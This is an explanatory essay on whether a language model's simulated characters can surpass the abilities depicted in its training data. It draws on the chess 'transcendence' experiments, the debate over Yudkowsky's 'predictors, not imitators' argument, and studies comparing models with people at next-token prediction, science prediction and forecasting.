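# Whether a simulated character can be more capable than what its training data depicts

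## Predictors, characters and the meaning of "more capable than the data"

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Most people know such models as chatbots, or as agents that write software and run errands online. Given a stretch of text, the network returns probabilities for what comes next. Running it in a loop produces new text, which can be in the voice of a chess player, a Victorian naturalist or an AI assistant. People wrote most of the text it learned from, which suggests that these characters can be only as able as their human sources. Whether that is true depends on how the training works and on what counts as the ability in the text.

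Many arguments about danger from AI depend on a system that plans, persuades or does science so much better than the people who would have to stop it that it gains a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to prevail over all opposition. If a system that works by playing characters cannot be more capable than the people depicted in its training data, those arguments work only if the extra ability comes from somewhere else or if speed and numbers alone are enough to gain that advantage.

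### From prediction to generated text

Training starts with a very large collection of documents, such as books, articles, computer code and forum threads. Software splits them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives the network the opening of a document. The network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program computes a penalty by comparing those probabilities with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. They call this stage pretraining and the resulting network a base model.

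The penalty is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true next token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is one half and 4.6 when it is 1 in 100, so confident mistakes incur large penalties. To lower its average penalty, the network must learn more than grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To continue it well, the network needs the procedure for long multiplication, just as it needs the rules of chess to continue a wide range of chess games.

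The average penalty is lowest when the probabilities match the real frequencies in the data, mistakes included. Suppose 70% of the players who reach a certain chess position find the good move and 30% blunder. A network that predicts 70% and 30% has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that puts 99% on the good move has an average penalty of 1.39. Pretraining therefore penalises a network for predicting better play than people produce.

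A program turns predictions into text by sampling. It draws a token at random according to the network's probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in for the next draw. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the possible continuations as a branching tree. Each draw follows one branch, so the same opening can lead to very different documents. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature 1, the program uses the probabilities unchanged, and the chess blunder appears in 30% of samples. Lower temperatures favor more probable tokens. At 0.5, the blunder's share falls to about 16%, and near zero the program takes the most probable token almost every time.

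### The predictor and its characters

The network that assigns the probabilities is different from the person who seems to be talking. The pseudonymous writer janus made this distinction in a 2022 essay, "Simulators", which calls the network a simulator and the figures in its text simulacra. janus compared the network to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who fails an exam and one who passes, so the failure doesn't show that the laws rule out a better answer. Likewise, one network can produce a chess master in one text and a beginner in the next. A poor answer shows the limits of the character, but the network might do better in another role.

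The word "simulator" can mislead because it suggests that the network contains a copy of the world and runs it forward in time. "Predictor" implies less about how the network works and still lets us distinguish the network from its characters. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how accounts of these characters have changed since janus. Early accounts treated them as fleeting products of role-play. Newer ones give more weight to a single lasting character, the Assistant, which developers shape in post-training, the later training that turns a base model into a product.

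Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to illustrate that a base model does not commit to a single character. A user asks the model to think of an object and then asks it yes-or-no questions. At the end the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, because it had never settled on one. On their account, the same is true of the speaker in a dialogue. Many possible speakers fit the text so far, and each new line narrows the range. They add that the network behind these speakers can do everything that any of its possible characters can do, and perhaps more.

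That is a minimum for the predictor's capability, and janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis" gives a maximum for the character's. Under the thesis, a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to a limit set by the model's own capability. (The name comes from an older thesis in AI theory, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.) There is no lower limit, because even a strong predictor has to predict bad chess accurately to keep its penalty low. There is an upper limit because a network that cannot work out strong moves can still describe a grandmaster and his manner, but his moves will be no better than those the network can find.

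The thesis matters here because this limit depends on the training data only indirectly, through the power the network gained by training on them. The thesis concerns what is possible in principle. It leaves open how much power a network gains from predicting human text, and whether any particular prompt brings that power out. janus went further and argued that the most one can learn from a dataset is the structure of the world that all its examples jointly imply, which may be much more than the best example displays. In the same sentence, janus conceded that extracting this knowledge may not be trivial.

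### Four things the data can depict

People who argue about whether a simulated character can be "more capable than the data" often have different standards in mind.

"More capable than the data" can mean more capable than the best single author in the data, or more capable than all the authors combined. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that human experts specialise, so a system that only matched each expert in their own field would be far more capable than any one of them. A character who is both a first-rate liver surgeon and a first-rate tax lawyer may exceed every individual author without exceeding all of them combined.

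Text also records the output of processes that no single person could carry out by thinking. Chess programs play games and people post the moves. A ten-page physics paper may summarize a year's work by forty people, with the dead ends left out. The LessWrong post suggests thinking of the internet as text written by the entire universe, with humans as the part that does the typing. On this reading, the bar is the ability of any process whose output someone recorded, which can be far greater than that of any person working unaided.

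Finally, a text can describe an ability without demonstrating it. A novelist can assert that her detective is the greatest mind of the age, or that a machine has cured every disease, without being able to do what they do, so the text contains little of their reasoning. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, had something similar in mind when he proposed asking a good enough network what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists. In the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel asked where the network would get that insight. Sutskever replied that it could come from the data of ordinary people, because predicting them well means understanding what makes them act as they do. He was claiming that the network could turn described ability into real ability by extrapolating from that data, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree",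 which a description alone would not allow.

Chess shows how much the choice matters, because players have numerical ratings and the records are public. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *ChessGPT*, assembled a training collection that covers almost the whole range of ratings. It contains 17.5 million games from Lichess, where most players are rated between 1000 and 2000; 440,000 games by 245 professionals, who are typically rated between 2000 and 2800; and 3 million games between chess programs, which are rated between 2800 and 3700. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated *d* points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half.

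A character that learned from this collection and plays at 2850 would outrank every human in the data. In 100 games, it would score more than 99 points against an amateur rated 2000 and less than one against the best of the recorded programs, which is rated 850 points above it. The comparison with the program is rough, since the programs earned their ratings mainly by playing each other. The character is superhuman, but whether it is more capable than its data depends on which games one means.

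In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on Lichess games after removing every player above a chosen rating. With the cap at 1000 or 1300, the network played at about 1500 when they set the temperature close to zero. With the cap at 1500, it did not play better than the players in its data. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to an implicit majority vote, in which the idiosyncratic errors of many players cancel out. If they are right, the network with the two lower caps played better than every player in its data, but may have expressed only what those players jointly displayed.

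| Meaning of "what the data depicts" | Zhang and colleagues' network, games capped at 1000, playing at about 1500 | Imagined character trained on Feng and colleagues' collection, playing at 2850 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single human author | Above | Just above |
| All human authors pooled | Probably not above, since pooling accounts for the gain | Unknown: a vote among 245 professionals might also beat each of them |
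| Any recorded process | Above, since the data hold only games by weak players | Far below the best chess programs |
| Ability only described | Does not apply: the data are bare moves | Below, if any of the chess books tells of a perfect player |

Developers also move these bars when they choose what data to include. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI filtered the chess games in GPT-4's training data to include only those between players rated 1800 or higher. This kind of filter raises the average skill of the players in the data without changing the skill of the best one.

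### The ceiling claim

The ceiling claim is that a character cannot exceed the ability demonstrated in the training data. In conversation, it is usually stated in terms of human ability. Patel, for example, suggested to Sutskever that next-token prediction might help machines match human performance but never surpass it. The LessWrong post rejects the claim but explains the reasoning behind it. A network could in principle predict text by modelling the humans who wrote it, so training seems not to push it to become more able than they are. Human writing will not contain proofs of theorems that no human can prove, and a predictor is not penalized for failing to supply them.

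A stronger version applies to any demonstrator, human or not. Training by imitation aims to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, so a network that succeeds fully makes the same good moves and the same blunders at the same rate, and one that falls short is a flawed copy. More data, larger networks and longer training bring the copy closer to the original, but nothing in the procedure can make it better than the original. Anyone who accepts this should expect progress to level off as models approach the best of their sources, even if it has been fast so far.

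With several demonstrators the argument becomes a short proof, which Zhang and colleagues supply. Let *k* experts answer the same questions, each equally often, and write *f*₁ to *f*ₖ for their habits of answering. Training that reaches the lowest possible log loss yields the average of those habits, *f̄*. Let *R* be the expected quality of the answers on whatever test one likes. The expected quality of an average is the average of the expected qualities, so

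*R*(*f̄*) = (1/*k*) × [*R*(*f*₁) + … + *R*(*f*ₖ)] ≤ the largest *R*(*f*ᵢ).

An average cannot exceed its largest member. If three experts answer 90%, 60% and 30% of the questions correctly, a perfect imitator of all three gets 60%, their average.

The proof is correct, but it covers less than the casual claim. It applies to text sampled from a perfect copy at temperature 1, and Zhang and colleagues' own chess networks played better than their training data at lower temperatures. It also assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Zhang and colleagues note that without this assumption, a predictor that weights the experts differently from question to question might outperform them all.

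The proof also doesn't require the best expert to be human. The LessWrong post argues this point using games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. If such games are in the training text, a network that can play at Stockfish's level will predict them better and receive a lower penalty, even if a human typed them in. The post does not claim that a language model will learn to play that well, because the network's design may not allow it. That would be a limit on the predictor's power, the kind janus had in mind, and it would apply no matter who or what produced the games.

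## Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

The ceiling claim assumes that predicting a text requires no more ability than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about danger from AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that prediction often requires much more ("GPT" here stands for language models in general). He points out that people can write whatever they like, or whatever they have just looked up, and it counts as human text. A predictor incurs a low penalty only if it gave a high probability to the particular word the writer chose.

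### Factoring, in bits

Yudkowsky starts with a list in which every line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. (A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself.) For example, the writer of the line "8051 = 83 × 97" picked 83 and 97 and multiplied them, which takes a minute with pencil and paper. A predictor works from left to right, so it has seen only "8051 =" of that line when it assigns probabilities to the next number.

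Here it is easier to measure the penalty in bits, using base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones. The penalty for predicting a fair coin toss is then one bit. Suppose a predictor has learned from earlier lines that both factors have two digits and that the smaller comes first, but it cannot do arithmetic. If it spreads its guess evenly over the 21 two-digit primes, it gives 83 a probability of 1/21, and the penalty is log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. A predictor that can estimate sizes can narrow the options, because the smaller factor cannot exceed the square root of 8051, which is just under 90, or be less than 8051/97, which is 83. That leaves 83 and 89, and the penalty falls to 1 bit. A predictor that can also divide will rule out 89 and incur almost no penalty.

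So training favors every step from guessing towards factoring, even if nobody who contributed to the list ever factored anything. This depends on the product coming first, as in "8051 = 83 × 97". In "83 × 97 = 8051", no skill helps predict the factors, which the writer picked at random, and predicting the product takes only multiplication. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing would have the same total penalty for either order, but real predictors have limited computing and find the product-first order much harder.

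The gap becomes enormous with large primes, as *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) shows in a short proof. A computer can quickly write sentences of the form "The prime factors of *m* are *p* × *q*" by picking two large random primes and multiplying them. If an efficient language model could predict such sentences well, anyone could factor *m* by giving the model the sentence up to "are" and letting it continue. But cryptographers commonly assume that, once the primes are long enough, no efficient method can factor their product even 1% of the time. If that assumption is right, no efficient language model can predict these sentences well.

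### Why writers have an advantage

Few documents list prime factors, but Yudkowsky gives several other cases in which the writer has the easier job. One involves hash functions, which turn any text into a short string of characters and are designed to be easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Someone who posts a hash followed by the original text only had to run the function, while a predictor has to work out the text from the hash. If the original consists of eight random lowercase letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and a predictor that cannot reverse the hash incurs a penalty of about 38 bits. There are no halfway steps like those in the factoring example, because a good hash doesn't show whether a guess is close.

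Fiction can also be harder to predict than to write. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, quote Sutskever's example of a murder mystery that eventually names the criminal. To predict the name reliably, a network has to work out from the clues who did it. The novelist may have chosen the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards.

In both cases the text leaves out something that the writer knew. This does not hold for all text. In the comments on Yudkowsky's EA Forum post, titotal argued that a future network trained only on human chess games would learn to model someone like Magnus Carlsen at his best, and would still lose badly to Stockfish. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, accepted that a predictor does not need to surpass the process that produced a record if the record lists each step after its causes. But text often gives an outcome before the events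 that led to it, and then the predictor has to reason backwards.

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it when the writer only records what happened and the predictor has to work it out. Scientists read their results off their instruments, whereas a predictor that has processed only the methods section of their paper has to forecast them. A journalist reports the day's events, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter post, gives another example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors confronted with a new disease write case histories, such as that of a bat farmer who arrives with a cough and later develops a fever. They can record this without understanding the disease. A crude predictor can guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough", but to keep improving, it eventually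 needs something like a theory of how the disease progresses.

Writers also have more time than a model predicting their text. People spend hours or days drafting much of what they publish, and the first line of a proof may contain an idea that took its author a month to find. A language model makes one pass through its layers to predict each token, and Yudkowsky put the length of that pass at perhaps 200 successive steps for GPT-4.

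Yudkowsky's argument about mistakes is less convincing. A pupil who forgets to carry writes 47 + 38 = 75 without trying to get it wrong. To predict 75, a network must have learned from earlier sums that this pupil doesn't carry. Yudkowsky concludes that a network can predict a speaker's errors without being as error-prone as the speaker, just as an actress can play someone who makes mistakes without being equally prone to them. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the same faulty procedure that produced it, which takes no more ability than the pupil has. Random slips don't come from such a procedure, but usually nothing in the text would let anyone predict them.

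For one kind of resource, memory, mathematicians have a general result. As *Ideal stochastic process modeling with post-quantum quasiprobabilistic theories* (2024) sets out, every random process of a broad class satisfies

*C*μ ≥ *C*g ≥ **E**.

*C*μ is the memory that the smallest optimal predictor of the process needs, *C*g is the memory that the smallest generator needs, and **E** is how much information the process's past carries about its future. The first inequality holds because sampling from an optimal predictor's probabilities turns it into a generator, so generating never takes more memory than predicting. It can take less, because a generator may hold information about what it will produce next that its output so far does not reveal, as the novelist does.

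*Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) identifies the generator that needs the least memory for a simple family of processes, which emit 0s and 1s with odds that depend only on the previous symbol. Predicting these processes can take more memory than generating them, and the gap is largest when the symbols are almost independent of one another. Past symbols then give very little information about future ones, so the extra memory barely improves the predictions. Memory is much narrower than intelligence, but the result supports Yudkowsky's general point that prediction can demand more than generation.

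### What a dataset can teach

Yudkowsky's argument is about what training rewards, while janus addresses how much there is to learn, claiming that a model can learn the structure behind all the examples in a dataset. For example, a collection of diaries by lost travellers might not record a single good route, but together the diaries could contain enough information to draw a map, and someone with the map could find a shorter way than any of the travellers did. Similarly, a long enough list of products and their factors contains all the information needed to discover how multiplication works, and from that one can work out how to factor.

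*The Limit of Language Models*, a later forum post, uses that claim to argue for a stronger one, that models which minimise predictive loss on humanity's text converge in the limit towards general intelligence. Even if this is true, it does not establish how close any real network will get to that limit.

Finzi and colleagues tested a small version of the idea. They argue that when computing is limited, a model can learn things that the process that produced its data did not use, even though the log loss rewards matching that process. Their reason is that a program that can produce samples may be useless for working out how probable a given sample was.

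In one experiment, a program drew up a random table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each of the others. It printed the table with part of it missing, then 512 symbols generated from the complete table. The program had the whole table and never had to infer anything, but the network trained on its output learned to estimate the missing part from the symbols so far. The network also used the part of the table it could see, and its loss reached the theoretical best for a predictor that does both.

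They found that this kind of learning could take much more computing on a harder problem. In this problem, the program took a random row of 32 bits and scrambled it with four rounds of a simple rule known as Rule 30. The network had to predict the scrambled row after seeing the original with *h* of its bits removed. No predictor can get the average penalty below *h* bits, because the missing bits are random. The network reached that minimum, but the computing needed to train it grew exponentially with *h*, as one would expect if it was learning to check all 2^*h* possible values of the missing bits.

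A chess experiment in the same paper suggests that harder prediction can produce skill that is useful for other tasks. Finzi and colleagues trained some networks on Lichess games written as a list of moves followed by the final position, and others on the same games with the final position first. Recovering the moves from the position is much harder than working out the position from the moves, and the second group had a higher loss. Finzi and colleagues had predicted that the harder order would force networks to build a richer representation of the board. After further training on two new tasks, the two groups did about equally well at chess puzzles, but the second was significantly more accurate at judging which side stood better and by how much. The advantage in learned structure disappeared when the networks were trained with little computing, and the experiment does not show superhuman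 chess.

### An incentive is different from an attained skill

Training may not produce a network that factors, even if factoring would lower its penalty. For *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) generated 100 million lines from pairs of primes below 100,000 and trained a network with about 400 million weights to predict them backwards, from the product to the factors. Without any information about the product, the penalty for predicting the larger prime would be about 13.0 bits. The network's average penalty was 12.1 bits, so it had extracted less than one bit from the product. Once it had the larger prime as well, its penalty for the smaller one was only 0.03 bits, which means that it had more or less learned to divide.

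An ordinary computer can factor numbers of this size almost instantly by trying every possible prime. The numbers are far too small for the hardness of factoring to matter much, so the problem here was the network and its training.

Training can fail even when the network is big enough. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. It got fewer than 1% right, and so did a version with 12 layers. The network quickly learned the digits at the two ends of the answer but failed to learn most of the middle ones, which depend on many pairs of digits at once. The same two-layer design reached 100% when the training examples included the intermediate steps at first and then gradually dropped them. A network of that size can therefore do the multiplication, and ordinary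 training would have rewarded it for doing so, but the small adjustments to its weights never produced that ability.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication more to the layout of the numbers than to the task itself, because long multiplication on paper needs only two digits and a carry at each step. If so, changing the format could help, but success would still depend on more than the incentive.

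Cao and Vempala's main theorem is more encouraging. It concerns recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time with a limited working memory. If training minimises the log loss at a suitable network size, no checker of limited size and running time can distinguish the network's output from real text by looking at any *k* tokens in a row. This is compatible with their proof about factoring, even though a program that checks factors by multiplying them is small, because the theorem allows the network's running time to grow faster than exponentially with *k*. The theorem also assumes that training finds the minimum, which it failed to do in Bai and colleagues' standard setup.

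Rare skills are also harder to learn because they lower the average penalty very little. Suppose that one token in a million is the first factor in a line like "8051 = 83 × 97". Learning to factor would then lower the average penalty by 4.4 millionths of a bit per token. Improving every token's prediction by only a thousandth of a bit would lower it more than 200 times as much. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* made the general point that there is a great deal of easier text, and that learning to predict it reduces the penalty more. The commenter also expected networks to memorise very hard sequences that recur in training, which lowers the penalty without adding any skill.

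Some text is random. Yudkowsky imagined a mind that has read someone's entire social media history and can predict, with 20% probability, the next nonsense word the person will make up. Kulveit thought this was far beyond even superintelligence. He argued that a system with limited computing power would not use much of it to model such strings, especially when reversing the process that produced them takes a lot of computation.

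Another LessWrong commenter objected that Yudkowsky had given no reason to think that real networks could ever predict so well, and that the burden of proof was on him. Yudkowsky had already conceded part of this in the post, saying that GPT obviously won't predict the factors of large numbers. Someone else replied that a system can be dangerous without being able to reverse hashes. That seems right, so the extreme cases matter less than they first appear to. They show that the incentive to predict better does not stop at human level, but experiments are needed to find out how far it will take a network, and in which subjects.

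### "Harder than being an actual human"

Near the end of his post, Yudkowsky calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs are training on a task harder than being an actual human, and this sentence drew the sharpest dispute. He inferred that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking like humans. Kulveit replied the next day, agreeing that learning to predict the internet does not stop at human intelligence, but he thought parts of the reasoning were wrong.

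His first objection was that human brains also work partly by predicting what their senses will deliver, and that this task has no upper limit either. A friend of his had analysed data from the particle collider that found the Higgs boson, work that requires a brain to model the combined results of vast numbers of collisions. If both tasks are unlimited, neither is harder in principle. He thinks people differ from GPTs in the data they predict, how their minds are built and how much computing they have. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander similarly argues that people are next-token predictors in the same sense as AIs, with sense data in place of tokens.

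Kulveit then added that the comparison looked like a "type error", because predicting text is a task, while being human suggests a level of performance. To compare the two, one has to set a standard for each. Predicting one's senses well enough to function as a typical person is clearly easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly, but that is not very informative. With realistic standards, neither is clearly easier, since people cannot predict text as well as GPT-4 does and GPT-4 cannot do what a typical person does.

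Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the narrower claim that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task". He was disputing the usual argument for the ceiling claim. He agreed that the network's task is not harder than the tasks humans evolved for if one imagines perfect performance at both. Kulveit accepted the narrower claim but still thought the post argued for it badly. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* largely agreed with Kulveit and preferred the older LessWrong post with the Stockfish example.

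The narrower claim still holds after the exchange, and it is the one that matters for the ceiling claim. It does not so easily imply that GPTs will think in unhuman ways, since two systems can develop similar methods for different tasks.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, used a game to explain why a task's difficulty is, by itself, weak evidence of the ability of whoever attempts it. In his version of rock-paper-scissors, you see an encrypted copy of your opponent's move before you choose yours. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in some sense makes the game much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who ignores the encrypted message and wins a third of the time has done nothing impressive. Christiano expected language models to become much smarter than humans in the limit. He also guessed that reaching GPT-4's level at predicting text was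 much easier than reaching a human level at what humans do.

Christiano then asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what people would say, or *by* predicting what they would say. One could ask the model directly how a news story will turn out, or have it write out a person's step-by-step reasoning about the story. If the written reasoning gives the better forecast, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that work for people. Christiano thought each method would be better in some ways. The direct forecast can draw on tacit knowledge of news stories that people lack, but the imitated reasoning seemed more useful for most economically valuable work. A sufficiently powerful predictor would gain almost nothing from copying human steps, but he expected AI to transform the world well before any model became that powerful.

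## How language models compare with people at prediction and recall

It is better to judge a model's score at predicting text by having people try the same task than by asking how hard the task is. A few researchers have made this comparison, and others have compared people and models at predicting the results of experiments and world events.

### Guessing the next token

The main direct test comes from *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), which reports two experiments using random passages from a large collection of web pages.

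In the first, a website showed 60 people a passage one token at a time. The players were staff and advisers of an AI safety laboratory and members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour. They entered the token they thought most likely to come next, then saw the correct one. Across 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, then one of the best models, was right 56% of the time. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3, beat every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each scored between 26% and 32%.

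Some of the gap may arise because people aren't used to guessing tokens that are pieces of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell whether this was because word fragments had confused the players or because the filter removed many rare names, which models recall better than people do.

Picking the top token is not quite what models train to do, because the log loss depends on the probability given to the true token. The second experiment therefore estimated people's probabilities. Nobody can write down 50,000 of them, and asking how likely the true token is would give it away. But it is enough to know how likely a person finds each other token *compared with* the true one. If *h*(*x*) is the person's probability for token *x* and *y* is the true token, then

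*h*(*y*) = 1 / Σₓ [*h*(*x*)/*h*(*y*)],

because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1. For example, suppose there are only three tokens, and someone finds the first wrong one twice as likely as the true one and the second half as likely. The ratios are 1, 2 and 0.5, which add up to 3.5, so the person gives the true token a probability of 1/3.5, or about 29%.

Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 participants a passage and two candidates for the next token, one of them real. Participants gave the probability that a particular one was real, choosing from 11 values between 1% and 99%. Comparing the real token with every alternative would have required 50,000 ratios, so the researchers drew the wrong tokens from a language model, GPT-2 small, and corrected for how often it would produce each one. They put other models through the same procedure. The participants predicted the next token less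 well than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million weights.

This second result is less certain than the first. It rests on 120 passages and treats all participants as if they shared one set of probabilities. Some participants found the scoring system hard to understand, and people who are bad at expressing confidence as a percentage would score poorly even if they had a good sense of what came next. Shlegeris and colleagues concluded that they had reasonable evidence that people performed worse than the models, but no precise measure of human performance.

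People write far more coherent text than GPT-2 but predict text less well than models of its size, because a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to assign good probabilities to all the plausible ones. Prediction therefore rewards noticing things a reader would ignore, such as how often a certain kind of website uses a certain phrase, and remembering obscure facts and names. The experiments support Yudkowsky's narrower claim that being an actual human is not enough for GPT's task. However, predicting text better than people implies little about the characters a model can play, since GPT-2 did so and still could not play anyone who wrote as well as people do.

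Later comparisons are small. In *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication* (2024), 13 people tried to predict the next clause of a story, and researchers judged whether each prediction had essentially the right meaning. ChatGPT correctly predicted eight clauses that none of the six or seven people who tried them got right, though it may have memorized some of the stories.

Much of the newer research accepts that models outperform people and studies how their predictions differ from people's. Psychologists have long used language models to estimate how predictable each word is to a reader, because people read predictable words faster. At first, models that predicted words better also matched human reading times more closely. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) argues that the best models have become poor stand-ins for readers because they remember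 far more, both from training and from earlier in the text. Researchers also measure predictability by asking people to fill in the next word of a sentence and recording what share choose each word. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) cites several studies in which models' probabilities differ meaningfully from those shares.

### Predicting the results of experiments

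Some tokens report the result of an experiment, so predicting them means forecasting that result. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, using a benchmark called BrainBench. They took abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote a second version of each, changing the result but keeping the text coherent. The task was to pick the original.

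The 171 human experts, mostly doctoral students, postdocs and academic staff, were right 63.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People in the top fifth for self-reported expertise on an item were right 66.2% of the time. The 15 language models averaged 81.4%, and each beat the human average. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, and some had only 7 billion weights.

Luo and colleagues computed the probability each model assigned to the two versions and counted the more probable one as its choice, rather than asking the model to pick. BrainBench therefore measures the network's predictions directly. Base models did better than versions tuned for conversation, and the researchers suspected that the tuning interferes with scientific inference. If so, the network's probabilities contained information that became harder to extract after it was tuned into an assistant.

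Memorization probably doesn't explain the result. The models showed no sign of having memorized the abstracts, and they did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online in advance, than on later ones. They did much worse when given only the sentences that differed, so they were also using the background and methods. The items that were hard for people were mostly not the ones that were hard for models. The correlation in difficulty was only 0.15 between people and models, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text in reverse order also excelled at BrainBench, so those models did not learn about neuroscience by reading as people do.

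Choosing between two finished abstracts is easier than predicting what will happen, and newer tests are harder. For *SciPredict* (2026), experts and models predicted the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences, and the models had no access to web search. The experts were right about 20% of the time, and some models did slightly better. But the experts were much better at judging which outcomes they could predict. They got 80% right where they had rated a prediction feasible and 5% where they had rated it infeasible, while the models lacked this ability. On BrainBench, by contrast, the models were more accurate when the probabilities they assigned to the two versions were further apart. The tests are too different for a firm conclusion, but a network's probabilities may be a better guide to its uncertainty than what its character says.

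*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested models on 3,068 effects from 39 papers whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The models made their forecasts from the plans that researchers had filed before running their studies. These forecasts were substantially better than predicting no effect or the average effect in other papers, but beating these simple rules does not show that the models would beat economists. The models also gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty, since the true values fell within their stated ranges about as often as they should.

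*Science Prediction Universe* (2026) also leaves people out of its main ranking, which compares AI agents with each other on 116 tasks in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. Each agent must commit to a prediction before it can see the outcome. These agents can search the literature and run simulations before answering, so their scores reflect a whole research process, whereas BrainBench measured only the probabilities a network assigns to text.

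### Forecasting world events

Forecasting has the best human comparison groups, because some people do it professionally and have long records. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

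In 2025, the best human forecasters still predicted more accurately than the best language model. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasters reply. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. Members of the public had already fallen behind the best models, and their median forecast dropped from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd in a year.

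*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reported a much wider gap, with a median Brier score of 0.0225 for experts and a score of 0.1352 for OpenAI's o3. The experts' mean score was 0.1573, so if o3's figure is a mean, as Brier scores usually are, the comparison does not show that the experts were ahead.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

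This result depends on a statistical adjustment, which weakens it. The superforecasters last gave forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute uses the adjustment to compare them with systems that answered newer questions. *Not So Fast*, by the superforecasting company Good Judgment, compares this to a race that one side left two years ago. The institute had already warned that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

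The other problem is that forecasters see the current market price when they answer the market questions, so they can score well by staying close to it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and, after allowing for the number of tests, found none that had demonstrably beaten the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

Tournaments run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoid the first problem because people and AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots can't see the human forecasts. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best of 173 bots on 99 questions. The table gives the bot team's average score against the professionals in each tournament. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals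 did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Individual professional forecasters kept more of a lead. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four did in the summer. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds forecasting bots, withdrew his view of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. When he wrote in August, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in another Metaculus contest.

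Equal scores are weaker evidence of equal ability than they seem, because chance limits how well anyone can do. If an event has a true probability of 30%, a perfect forecaster who says 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and a forecaster who says 35% has an expected score of 0.2125. A hundred questions are far too few to detect a difference that small, so a bot could be somewhat better or worse than the professionals and still get about the same score in the tournament.

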